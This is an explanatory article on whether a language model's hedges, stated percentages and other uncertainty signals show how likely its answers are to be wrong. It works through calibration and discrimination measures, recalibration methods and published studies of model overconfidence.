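# Does an AI model's expressed uncertainty tell you how likely it is to be wrong?

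## What is the difference between a model's uncertainty and its chance of being wrong?

Some of what a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes is false. Many of its answers also carry an uncertainty signal, which is anything in or attached to an answer that indicates how sure the model is, such as a "probably", a percentage or a coloured label. The signal is sometimes close to the probability that the answer is wrong, and people often read it that way, but nothing guarantees that the two agree. The signal belongs to one answer, while a chance of being wrong comes from counting the right and wrong ones among many answers.

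Suppose someone asks a chatbot which vitamin deficiency causes the disease beriberi. It might reply "I think it's thiamine", "Thiamine, I'm 70% sure", or just "Thiamine". All three replies give the same correct answer. A reader who took "70% sure" to mean a 30% chance of error would be doubting a correct answer, but the reader doesn't know it is correct, so a signal of how likely it is to be wrong would help. "I think" suggests some doubt without saying how much, "70% sure" gives an amount without explaining where it came from, and the bare answer does neither, though bare answers can also be wrong. To judge how well any of these replies warns of error, the reader would need to know how often answers with the same signal turn out to be false, which none of the replies states.

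### What the reader sees and what stays inside the model

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "I think" or "possibly". Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, point out that people hedge not only out of doubt but also to be polite to a superior or to avoid blame later, and that they use strengtheners, such as "I am sure that", to persuade. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists "Wikipedia says" alongside "I'm sure" and "I think". It also covers implicit markers, such as a wealth of detail or a mention of the speaker's expertise, which can make an answer sound very sure even without such phrases.

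Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how likely it is to be right. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a procedure in which the researcher shows the model a question and its answer, asks for the probability that the answer is correct, and uses the reply as the confidence score. The model produces a number such as "70%" the same way it produces an answer such as "thiamine", by choosing tokens. The number may also be less exact than it looks. Ulmer and colleagues note that people usually treat multiples of five as approximations but take a number like 52 to be precise.

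An interface label comes from the people who build the product. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) colour each answer on a scale from red to green according to a risk score. They first adjust the score against a set of answers already graded right or wrong, so the label is based on a count of errors. Other labels are the same for every answer, like the ChatGPT notice that Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) quote in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

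Internal confidence is an estimate of how sure a model is, made without relying on what the model writes about itself. One source is the token probabilities. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) explains that before each token, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. An answer of several tokens therefore has several probabilities, which can be combined in more than one way. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, multiplying them gives 0.36, the model's probability of producing exactly that string. Their geometric mean is 0.71, and using it keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.

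Neither figure is the probability that the answer is true. "Thiamine" and "vitamin B1" name the same substance, so a model that always gives that substance as its answer may still split its probability between the two names. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, give this kind of reason for distrusting the likelihood of a particular wording. They add that chatbots usually generate text under settings that change how often an answer appears without changing its score, such as "temperature", which makes output more or less varied. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a way to avoid the wording problem by asking the model separately whether its answer is true and taking the probability it assigns to "true" rather than "false".

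Agreement among repeated answers is another source of uncertainty estimates. A researcher asks the model the same question ten times, and if seven replies name thiamine, agreement is 70%. This measures only how consistent the answers are, and a model that has learned a false claim can repeat it all ten times.

Chat users normally see the model's hedges, a percentage if they asked for one, and any label the product shows. Token probabilities are mostly used by programmers, although even companies that keep their models closed often return them, according to *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026). Anyone can measure agreement by asking the same question several times in new conversations. So "70%" could be a number the model wrote, an average of token probabilities, or the share of repeated replies that agree, and these can differ widely for the same answer.

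### Wrong out of how many?

Error likelihood is the share of wrong answers within a specified group of answers, and that group is the reference class. Without the group the number has no meaning. Imagine a company that keeps 1,000 answers from one chatbot and pays experts to grade them, with these invented results:

| Reference class | Answers | Wrong | Error likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
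| Medical answers | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Answers marked "70%" | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Medical answers marked "70%" | 20 | 9 | 45% |

The reply "Thiamine, I'm 70% sure" belongs in every row of the table, so its chance of being wrong can correctly be given as 12%, 20%, 30% or 45%, depending on the row. The 12% and 20% are base rates, the shares of all answers and of medical answers, respectively, that are wrong when the signal is ignored.

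Narrowing the class to fit the answer more closely leaves fewer answers for calculating an error rate. The company's log might hold only three replies about vitamin deficiencies, which is far too few. If the class contains only the thiamine answer, the error likelihood is either 0% or 100%. Detommaso and colleagues likewise note that once the question and the answer are fixed, the answer may simply be right or wrong, so its "probability" of being right is 1 or 0. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know whether the answer is right.

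Philosophers call this the problem of the reference class. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) discusses Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of the problem and illustrates it with Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who grouped patients by other features might have given her a different figure. Höltgen doubts that this is really a problem. On this view, no single class is the true one, and it is sensible to choose a prediction method that gets the counts right for the cases one cares about.

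That seems the right attitude for chatbot answers, and it means that the choice of class depends on the reader's purpose. In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) argue that a person who gets an answer with a given confidence wants to know how often similar answers with that confidence are right, for instance answers on the same topic. This suggests using the bottom row of the table for the beriberi question, though a rate based on only 20 answers is imprecise.

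### Calibration and discrimination

What a reader can learn about errors from a signal depends on its calibration and its discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. Steyvers and Peters call this sensitivity, and one measure they describe is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

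A signal can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. If a model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and marks every one "70%", its calibration is perfect because seven in ten of the answers marked "70%" are right. But the reader can't tell which three to check. Höltgen observes that a weather forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is in the same position.

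Now suppose the model writes "100%" beside the seven right answers and "99%" beside the three wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) uses this pattern as its example. Discrimination is perfect, so a reader who knew the pattern could find every error, but one who took "99%" at face value would trust three wrong answers.

Most useful signals would fall between these extremes. Suppose the model marks five of the ten answers "100%", all of them right, and the other five "40%", of which two are right. The signal is calibrated, and it also helps the reader choose which answers to check, though two of the five answers marked "40%" will turn out to be right.

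Höltgen's rain example shows why a reader needs both. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes one unit of annoyance and getting caught in the rain without one causes three, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. This rule works as intended only if the forecasts are calibrated on both sides of that threshold. But if the forecast is the same every day, the decision is too, however well calibrated the forecast is. Looking up a chatbot's answer is a similar precaution, a small inconvenience accepted to reduce the risk of a larger one. The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is true, but because it accompanies every answer, it cannot help anyone decide which ones to look up.

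### When "70% sure" does mean "30% likely to be wrong"

When a model writes "I'm 70% sure," this may simply mean that its answer has a 70% chance of being right and therefore a 30% chance of being wrong. That is a claim about error, and it can be false, so it is a mistake to treat it as a measurement. Somebody has to grade the answers given with that number to find out whether three in ten of them are wrong.

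Ulmer and colleagues distinguish two readings of probability, relative frequency and degree of belief. A stated "70%" might accurately report something like the model's degree of belief. Perhaps the model gives the same answer in seven out of ten repeated trials. Researchers call stated confidence faithful when it matches the model's internal confidence. Even then, half of the answers that the model marks "70%" could be false.

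We can infer a model's chance of being wrong from its expressed uncertainty only if someone has shown that the particular signal is calibrated on answers of this kind. A test of a model's token probabilities doesn't show whether the percentages it writes are calibrated, and a test of one model doesn't show whether another is.

The phrase "answers of this kind" is easier to overlook, but it matters because confidence can be calibrated over all answers and still be too high or too low on a particular topic. Manggala and colleagues give an example with four equally common question-and-answer pairs, all marked 0.8, whose chances of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, so the signal is perfectly calibrated overall. But the pairs with chances of 0.6 and 0.7 belong to one topic, so a user who asks only about that topic gets right answers 65% of the time, while a user who asks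 only about the other topic gets them 95% of the time. Detommaso and colleagues describe the same effect with questions about US state capitals and requests for citations in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics. Confidence could be systematically too low for the capitals and too high for the citations, yet perfectly calibrated over the two together. The company's table above contains another example. Across all topics, 30% of the answers marked "70%" are wrong, which matches the mark, but 45% of the medical answers with that mark are wrong.

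Höltgen uses a sampling argument to explain why a check on past answers can tell us about new ones. Suppose a model's confidence is on average 20 points away from its accuracy over some large body of answers. At most about 10% of the possible samples of 200 answers, and 0.4% of samples of 500, would show a gap of less than 5 points. A signal that passes a decent-sized test is therefore unlikely to be far off on average over the whole body. The argument covers only new answers that can be regarded as coming from the same body, so it fails if the tester samples geography questions and the user asks about drug doses. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a decision model for European languages, accordingly concludes that a model should be recalibrated for each new task.

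Even then, one might object that the 30% describes only the group and not the answer on the screen. TypeSafe, a vendor quoted in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), says its own product's rates "describe groups of predictions, not a guarantee about any single answer". Höltgen is more permissive, and holds that Jolie was entitled to treat 87% as her own risk, provided she understood that the figure depended on how her doctors had classified her. The permissive view is enough for deciding whether to look something up. The group's rate is the best guide available unless the reader knows something else that bears on the answer. If the reader knows that the question is medical, for example, the rate for all topics is no longer the right one to use.

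A hedge such as "I think" gives no percentage to subtract from 100, so the only way to estimate how likely a hedged answer is to be wrong is to collect answers of the relevant kind that contain the same phrase and count how many are wrong. Answers with no hedge have to be checked the same way.

### Doubt about the fact, the question or the world

The beriberi question has one settled answer, so any uncertainty about it comes from missing knowledge. Uncertainty from other sources relates differently to the chance of being wrong.

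*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which no amount of knowledge can settle until the asker says which championship. Another of its examples asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill, which is Alexander Hamilton's on the American bill and Viola Desmond's on the current Canadian one. A model that knows both might name Hamilton in six replies out of ten and Desmond in four, and its 60% agreement would reflect an unclear question. A model that knows only the American bill may answer "Hamilton" every time, and then perfect agreement hides the ambiguity. Whether "Hamilton" is an error depends on which country the asker had in mind. Nahum and colleagues stress that an ambiguous question calls for a clarifying question or no answer, while missing knowledge calls for a hedge, a search or a better model.

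Variation among a model's replies does not always reflect either kind of uncertainty. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can know an answer and still vary its wording because several phrasings are equally correct.

Uncertainty can also come from chance in the world. Michael and colleagues give the example of predicting the age at which a person will die from only their sex and current age. Even the best possible guess will often be wrong, because this information does not determine the outcome. Similarly, a forecaster calling a fair coin toss will be wrong half the time and should be "50% sure" of each call, but can be almost certain that the coin is fair. Confidence in the odds is therefore separate from confidence in a particular outcome. An answer such as "there is a 70% chance of rain" gives the odds but does not indicate how much to trust them.

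The boundaries are less firm than they look in these examples. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that whether a coin toss counts as chance or ignorance depends on the model used to analyze it, since someone with full knowledge of the coin's physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Researchers usually call missing knowledge "epistemic" uncertainty and irreducible variation "aleatoric", but they disagree about where ambiguity belongs. Nahum and colleagues count it as aleatoric, while Cole and colleagues put it in a separate category. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that sorting everything into these two categories creates conflicts and that underspecified questions deserve separate study. From a bare "60% sure", a reader can't tell whether to look the fact up,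 reword the question or accept the odds.

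## How can a signal follow errors and still be wrong as a probability?

A signal follows errors if wrong answers tend to get less confidence than right ones. This can be true even if all the confidence numbers are much too high, so discrimination (whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) and calibration (whether confidence matches actual accuracy) need separate measures.

### Four measures on ten answers

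Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 100% confidence in five answers, and four are right. It states 30% confidence in the other five, and two are right. Its accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is 0.6. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of answers, *p* is the confidence in an answer as a fraction, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy:

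overconfidence = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

The average confidence here is 0.65 and the accuracy is 0.60, so overconfidence is 0.05, or 5 points. It is this small only because two mistakes partly cancel. Answers marked "100%" are right 80% of the time, so their confidence is 20 points too high, while answers marked "30%" are right 40% of the time, so theirs is 10 points too low.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, doesn't let such mistakes cancel. The researcher sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the size of the gap in each group and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If group *k* has nₖ answers with average confidence pₖ and accuracy aₖ, then

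ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |pₖ − aₖ|

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. A real model may write many different percentages, so somebody has to decide how to group them. ECE is sensitive to this choice, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Bench*, a test of the confidence that 15 models state.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

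Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. The four right answers marked "100%" add nothing, and the wrong one adds 1. The two right answers marked "30%" add 0.49 each, and the three wrong ones add 0.09 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing it by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225.

A forecaster can't expect to improve a Brier score by exaggerating. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for medical predictions. Only the second term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. With a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives a worse 0.30. Statisticians call a score "proper" if stating the true probability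 gives the best expected score.

The remaining measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the measure of discrimination that compares randomly chosen right and wrong answers, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

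AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so changing the numbers does not affect it if their order stays the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026) give a short proof of this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. If the model had written "50%" and "15%" instead of "100%" and "30%", its AUROC would still be 0.71, but its ECE would rise from 0.15 to 0.275. Someone who used the numbers only to decide which answers to check first would still check them in the same order.

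### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score depends on calibration, on how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and on how hard the questions are. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate these influences. With one group for each distinct percentage, and *a* for the overall accuracy,

Brier score = calibration part − resolution part + base-rate part

calibration part = Σ (nₖ/n) × (pₖ − aₖ)²

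resolution part = Σ (nₖ/n) × (aₖ − a)²

base-rate part = a(1 − a)

The calibration part measures how far the marks are from the accuracy of the answers given those marks, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and higher is better. In the example, the parts are 0.025, 0.040 and 0.240, and 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 equals the original 0.225.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the calibration and resolution parts also come from scoring two other sets of numbers on the same answers. The first set replaces each mark with the accuracy of its group, so "100%" becomes 80% and "30%" becomes 40%. This lowers the score from 0.225 to 0.200, and the difference of 0.025 is the calibration part. The second set gives every answer 60%, the overall accuracy. It scores 0.240, which is 0.040 higher than the first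 set, and that difference is the resolution part.

If a model states the same confidence for every answer, equal to its overall accuracy *a*, each right answer adds (1 − a)² to the total score and each wrong answer adds a². A share *a* of the answers is right and 1 − a is wrong, so the average score is a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a², which simplifies to a(1 − a). The calibration and resolution parts of this score are both zero.

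A score of 0.225 is poor on these ten questions, because a constant forecast, which gives every answer the same percentage, would have scored 0.240. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) expresses such comparisons as a skill score, which is the improvement over the constant forecast divided by the constant forecast's score. Here the skill score is 0.015/0.240, or about 6%.

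The constant forecast does much better when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Hoessly points out that it scores 0.09 at an accuracy of 90% or 10%, and he therefore warns against comparing Brier scores between populations. He also warns that a low score doesn't establish good calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time could give badly chosen percentages and still score lower than the model in the example.

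The choice of baseline matters when someone reports that a model "beats" it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare their models with 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75), the score for guessing on four-option questions and stating 25% confidence each time. Their most accurate model was right 82.7% of the time. It could have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer, so 0.143 is a more demanding baseline for that model.

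The split is exact only if all the answers in a group have the same confidence. Siegert explains that when researchers group nearby percentages, the parts no longer add up exactly to the score. The mismatch is usually small. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which splits the scores of reasoning models, reports mismatches of 0.003 to 0.006 for the confidence that the models write. This written confidence had a large calibration error and low resolution. On the same answers, a probe, which is a small classifier that estimates correctness from a model's internal activations, had almost no calibration error and higher resolution.

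Poor calibration can also come from too much caution. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an image classifier that identified cancerous blood cells with 94% accuracy. Its original probabilities were too close to 50% for such an accurate system, and the calibration part of its Brier score was 0.036.

### A model forecasts its own success in mathematics

A set of forecasts about research mathematics shows how far a model's ranking of problems can diverge in quality from its stated probabilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study shapes and curved spaces. They told it to include only conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and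 to state a probability of success for each. It completed the list on August 12, 2026. Instances of the same model then worked on all 100 until September 1, searching the literature, running computations and reviewing one another's attempts.

Khaitan and colleagues had the claimed solutions written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, though some of the harder proofs assume standard geometric facts. They dropped 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and three did not state a clear true-or-false question. The other two were missing a condition, and the model's answers relied on that omission. In one of these, setting a parameter to zero made an equation hold for every function, so the "counterexample" did not disprove the conjecture its proposers intended.

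On the remaining 87 problems, the model's forecasts averaged 0.617, which corresponds to about 54 solved problems. It solved nine, a success rate of 0.103.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

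The forecasts were too high in every row, so the gaps don't cancel and ECE equals overconfidence, at about 0.513. The share of problems solved still rises down the table until the last row, which contains only one problem, and AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only a few of these problems would have done better starting with the highest forecasts than picking at random, but the percentages would have badly misled them.

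The Brier score was 0.351. Khaitan and colleagues point out that stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25. Always forecasting the base rate of success, 10.3%, would have scored 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.093. Nobody knew that rate beforehand, but the comparison shows how much the high stated probabilities worsened the score.

The rows of the table give an approximate split of the score. Calibration error adds 0.267, the base rate adds 0.093, and resolution subtracts 0.010. The total is 0.350 rather than 0.351 because of the grouping. Most of the score is therefore calibration error. Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its row would have cut the score to about 0.083. That is far below 0.351 but only slightly below 0.093, the score from always forecasting the base rate, even though the signal's AUROC of 0.714 can sound strong.

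Even the ranking is uncertain, because it rests on nine successes, some of which were related. One argument settled two linked problems, and a common method settled three others. Khaitan and colleagues resampled the 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, keeping related problems together, and got a 95% interval for AUROC of 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from random ranking. They also acknowledge that effort may have varied between problems. If the model worked longer on problems it considered promising, that could explain some of the ranking.

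The model also selected the problems, keeping only those it rated at 50% or more, so the study has no forecasts below that level. This selection tends to collect overestimates because it includes hard problems that the model mistakenly rates as easy and excludes easy ones that it mistakenly rates as hard. The overconfidence might be smaller on problems chosen by someone else.

These were also forecasts of success at a task, made before the main attempt, so whether they come true depends on the time, the tools and when the model gives up. When a chatbot writes "I'm 70% sure" beside an answer, the percentage is about whether that existing answer is true. The study is good evidence that a ranking can be useful even when the probabilities are far off, but 0.513 does not estimate how overconfident the model is about its ordinary answers.

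### Why one hedge means different risks in different places

Readers face the same difficulty when they try to put a number on a hedge such as "I think", because the chance that a hedged answer is wrong depends on how often the model is wrong overall.

Let *e* be the base rate of error, *w* the share of wrong answers that the model hedges, and *r* the share of right answers that it hedges. Among all answers, a share w × e is both wrong and hedged, and a share r × (1 − e) is both right and hedged. Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two:

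chance that a hedged answer is wrong = (w × e) / (w × e + r × (1 − e))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. One person asks it 1,000 easy questions and it gets 10% wrong, while another asks it 1,000 hard questions and it gets 40% wrong.

| Illustrative counts | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged and wrong | 60 | 240 |
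| Hedged and right | 135 | 90 |
| Unhedged and wrong | 40 | 160 |
| Unhedged and right | 765 | 510 |
| **Hedged answers that are wrong** | **31%** | **73%** |
| **Unhedged answers that are wrong** | **5%** | **24%** |

The model hedges the same way in both columns, and its hedges separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, with an AUROC of 0.725. But most hedged answers to the easy questions are right, while nearly three-quarters of hedged answers to the hard questions are wrong. An unhedged answer to a hard question is almost as likely to be wrong as a hedged answer to an easy one.

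This is quicker to see with odds. A hedge appears on 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, so it multiplies the odds of error by four. On the easy questions, the odds of error start at 1 to 9 and become 4 to 9, which is 31%. On the hard questions, they start at 2 to 3 and become 8 to 3, which is 73%. The reader gets only the fourfold increase from the hedge and has to find the starting odds elsewhere, so no single percentage printed beside the hedge could be correct for both people.

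Base rates can differ by much more than this. *HalluScan* (2026), a test of methods for detecting false statements by language models, reports false content in 2.5% of responses to commonsense questions and 93% of responses to scientific ones. If the illustrative model hedged at the same rates on both, a hedged answer would be wrong 9% of the time on the commonsense questions and 98% of the time on the scientific ones. One detector's confidence scores in *HalluScan* followed errors to some extent. Among the eighth of responses with the lowest scores, 73% contained false content. Among the eighth with the highest scores, which averaged 0.93, 36% still did.

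The calculation assumes that *w* and *r* stay the same across different kinds of questions. But a model might hedge more readily on subjects where it is often wrong, and then both rates would change along with the base rate.

### Recalibrating on past answers

If a model's percentages are consistently too high, a developer can correct them through recalibration. This means collecting graded answers, working out how often the answers at each confidence level are right, and showing that rate in place of the model's stated confidence on new answers. In the ten-answer example, the developer would show 80% whenever the model wrote "100%" and 40% whenever it wrote "30%".

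Ten answers are too few for that, and with many different percentages a separate correction for each would need a great deal of grading. Researchers usually fit a simple rule instead. Temperature scaling, in effect, raises the odds to a power. For 90% the odds of being right are 9 to 1, and a temperature of 2 takes the square root, giving 3 to 1, or 75%. In symbols, with logit(p) for the logarithm of the odds and σ for the function that turns it back into a probability,

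temperature scaling: new p = σ(logit(p) / T)

Platt scaling: new p = σ(s × logit(p) + b)

Platt scaling adds the constant *b*, which multiplies all the odds by the same factor. If that factor is one-third, the odds of 3 to 1 become 1 to 1, or 50%. This constant is sometimes necessary. Temperature scaling leaves 50% unchanged and never moves a number across 50%, so it could not have corrected the forecasts about conjectures, which all had to drop from 50% or more to around 10%. A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases as confidence rises.

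These methods correct the confidence numbers without finding any new errors. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, say that statistical correction can always improve reliability (their term for calibration) but not resolution. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Platt scaling kept the answers in the same order of confidence in all 22 combinations of model and task tested, so a reader who checks the hundred least confident answers would check the same hundred before and after the correction.

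Recalibration often works well on new questions of the same kind. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three sets of mathematics problems, using confidence from several open models' token probabilities. Both isotonic regression and Platt scaling generally reduced ECE, and isotonic regression often needed only about 50 graded examples. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence with a model's ability to answer a question rather than with a single response. In one case, it reports, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.32 to 0.04. When stated confidence was already nearly calibrated, the correction sometimes made it slightly worse.

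A developer has to test the correction on answers that weren't used to fit it. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that splitting a score on a single set of past forecasts overstates what recalibration could achieve. The 0.083 for the conjecture forecasts has this flaw because the success rates in the table come from the same 87 problems.

The larger problem arises when the questions change. Suppose a developer grades the easy questions from the hedging example, finds that 31% of the hedged answers are wrong, and labels every hedged answer with that figure. The label is accurate until people start to ask the hard questions, when 73% of the hedged answers are wrong. The developer could correct the label with Bayes' rule if they knew the new base rate of wrong answers and the model still hedged on 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. But the relation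 between confidence and correctness can change too, without any visible sign.

Afrin and Shihab construct an extreme case in which a model gives half its answers a 25% chance of being right and the other half a 75% chance. On an initial set of questions, both percentages match how often the answers are right. On a new set, the answers marked 25% are right 75% of the time, and those marked 75% are right 25% of the time. The model's overall accuracy is still 50%, and it uses each percentage as often as before. A developer who monitored only those two measures would miss the change, even though both percentages are now off by 50 points.

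They also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on new questions from ungraded answers alone, unless one assumes something about how the questions have changed. Two situations can look identical until somebody grades the answers, even if 25% of the answers are right in one and 75% in the other. Any method has to give the same probability in both, so it will be at least 25 points off in one of them.

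Real changes are usually less drastic, but they can still cause a correction to make the probabilities less accurate. Afrin and Shihab asked eight small open models to state the probability that another model's answer was correct, on eight kinds of task that included arithmetic, computer code and summaries. They fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, in all 448 combinations. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse than no correction in 34% of cases, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. A correction for the new base rate, estimated from ungraded answers, made it worse in 49%, which suggests that more than the base rate had changed. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 graded answers from the new task made the score worse least often, in 9% of cases.

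The original percentages of these small models were so poor that borrowed corrections still improved them on average. Four somewhat larger models started with better percentages, and borrowed Platt scaling made them worse in 55% of cases. Afrin and Shihab also tested one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Borrowed Platt scaling raised its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new task lowered it by the same amount. These figures are rough because each task had only 40 questions, and one commercial model can't represent the rest. Ma and colleagues also found uneven results when they moved corrections between sets of mathematics problems and between models. A correction could work in one direction and fail in the other.

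## How well do the percentages that models state match how often they are right?

The percentages that models state tend to be too high on difficult questions and too low on easy ones. The same model can therefore look cautious on one test and badly overconfident on another.

The early studies were encouraging. ffrench-Constant and colleagues credit two 2022 papers, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues and *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* by Lin, Hilton and Evans, with showing that models can express calibrated confidence if prompted in the right way. In 2023, *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian and colleagues suggested that simply asking for a probability could produce a useful one, even from a commercial model whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect. The same year, Xiong and colleagues reported in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*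 that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated. According to *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* by Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), Xiong's group also found that stated confidence was less accurate on tasks that require expertise.

These papers made it reasonable to believe that a model's stated percentages carry some information about how likely it is to be right, and that better models would correct the remaining inaccuracy. Later tests support the first belief more than the second.

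### Eleven models on six sets of questions

In May 2026, Michael and colleagues published a test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They had committed to most of the analysis beforehand. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points. The gap varied widely between the six question sets. The table shows the results for each set, averaged over the 11 models.

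| Question set | Task | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer, often a false one | 69% | 52% |

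If each set counts equally, average confidence is about 80% and accuracy is about 73%, so the gap is 7 points rather than 9. A different mix of questions could make the gap much larger or produce underconfidence instead.

The 59% for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, were right at least 95% of the time. The other seven were right between 29% and 45% of the time, with average confidence between 64% and 90%. GPT-4o stated 86% on average and was right 36% of the time, while o3 stated 82% and was right 97% of the time. A reader who saw a percentage in the eighties from each could not have told from the number which one to believe.

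In HaluEval, the researchers gave each model an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average, so it must have given high percentages to most of the false answers. The average for o3 was 54%, close to the share of answers that were true.

Some of these figures come from small or selected samples. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered in the required format, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of a usable answer. These were a tiny share of the responses, but it is odd for a study of confidence to exclude expressions of uncertainty.

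### Testing confidence against known probabilities

In most tests, researchers learn only whether each answer was right, so they need many answers to estimate the chance of success. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to calculate this chance for a single answer. They tell the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and ask it to guess the age at death. The model also states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculate the correct probability from US Social Security Administration life tables, which give the chance that a man or woman of each age will die before their next birthday.

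If the model guesses age *k* and the margin is *r* years, then

chance of being right = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age *i* from k − r to k + r

Here qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age, and Sᵢ is the chance that the person in question lives to age *i*. Suppose a woman has reached 98, the model guesses that she will die at 99, and a guess within one year counts as correct. With invented death rates of 30%, 33% and 36% at ages 98, 99 and 100, the chance that the guess is correct is 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.33) + (0.70 × 0.67 × 0.36), or about 70%. A model that states 70% has given the correct probability, whatever age she dies at.

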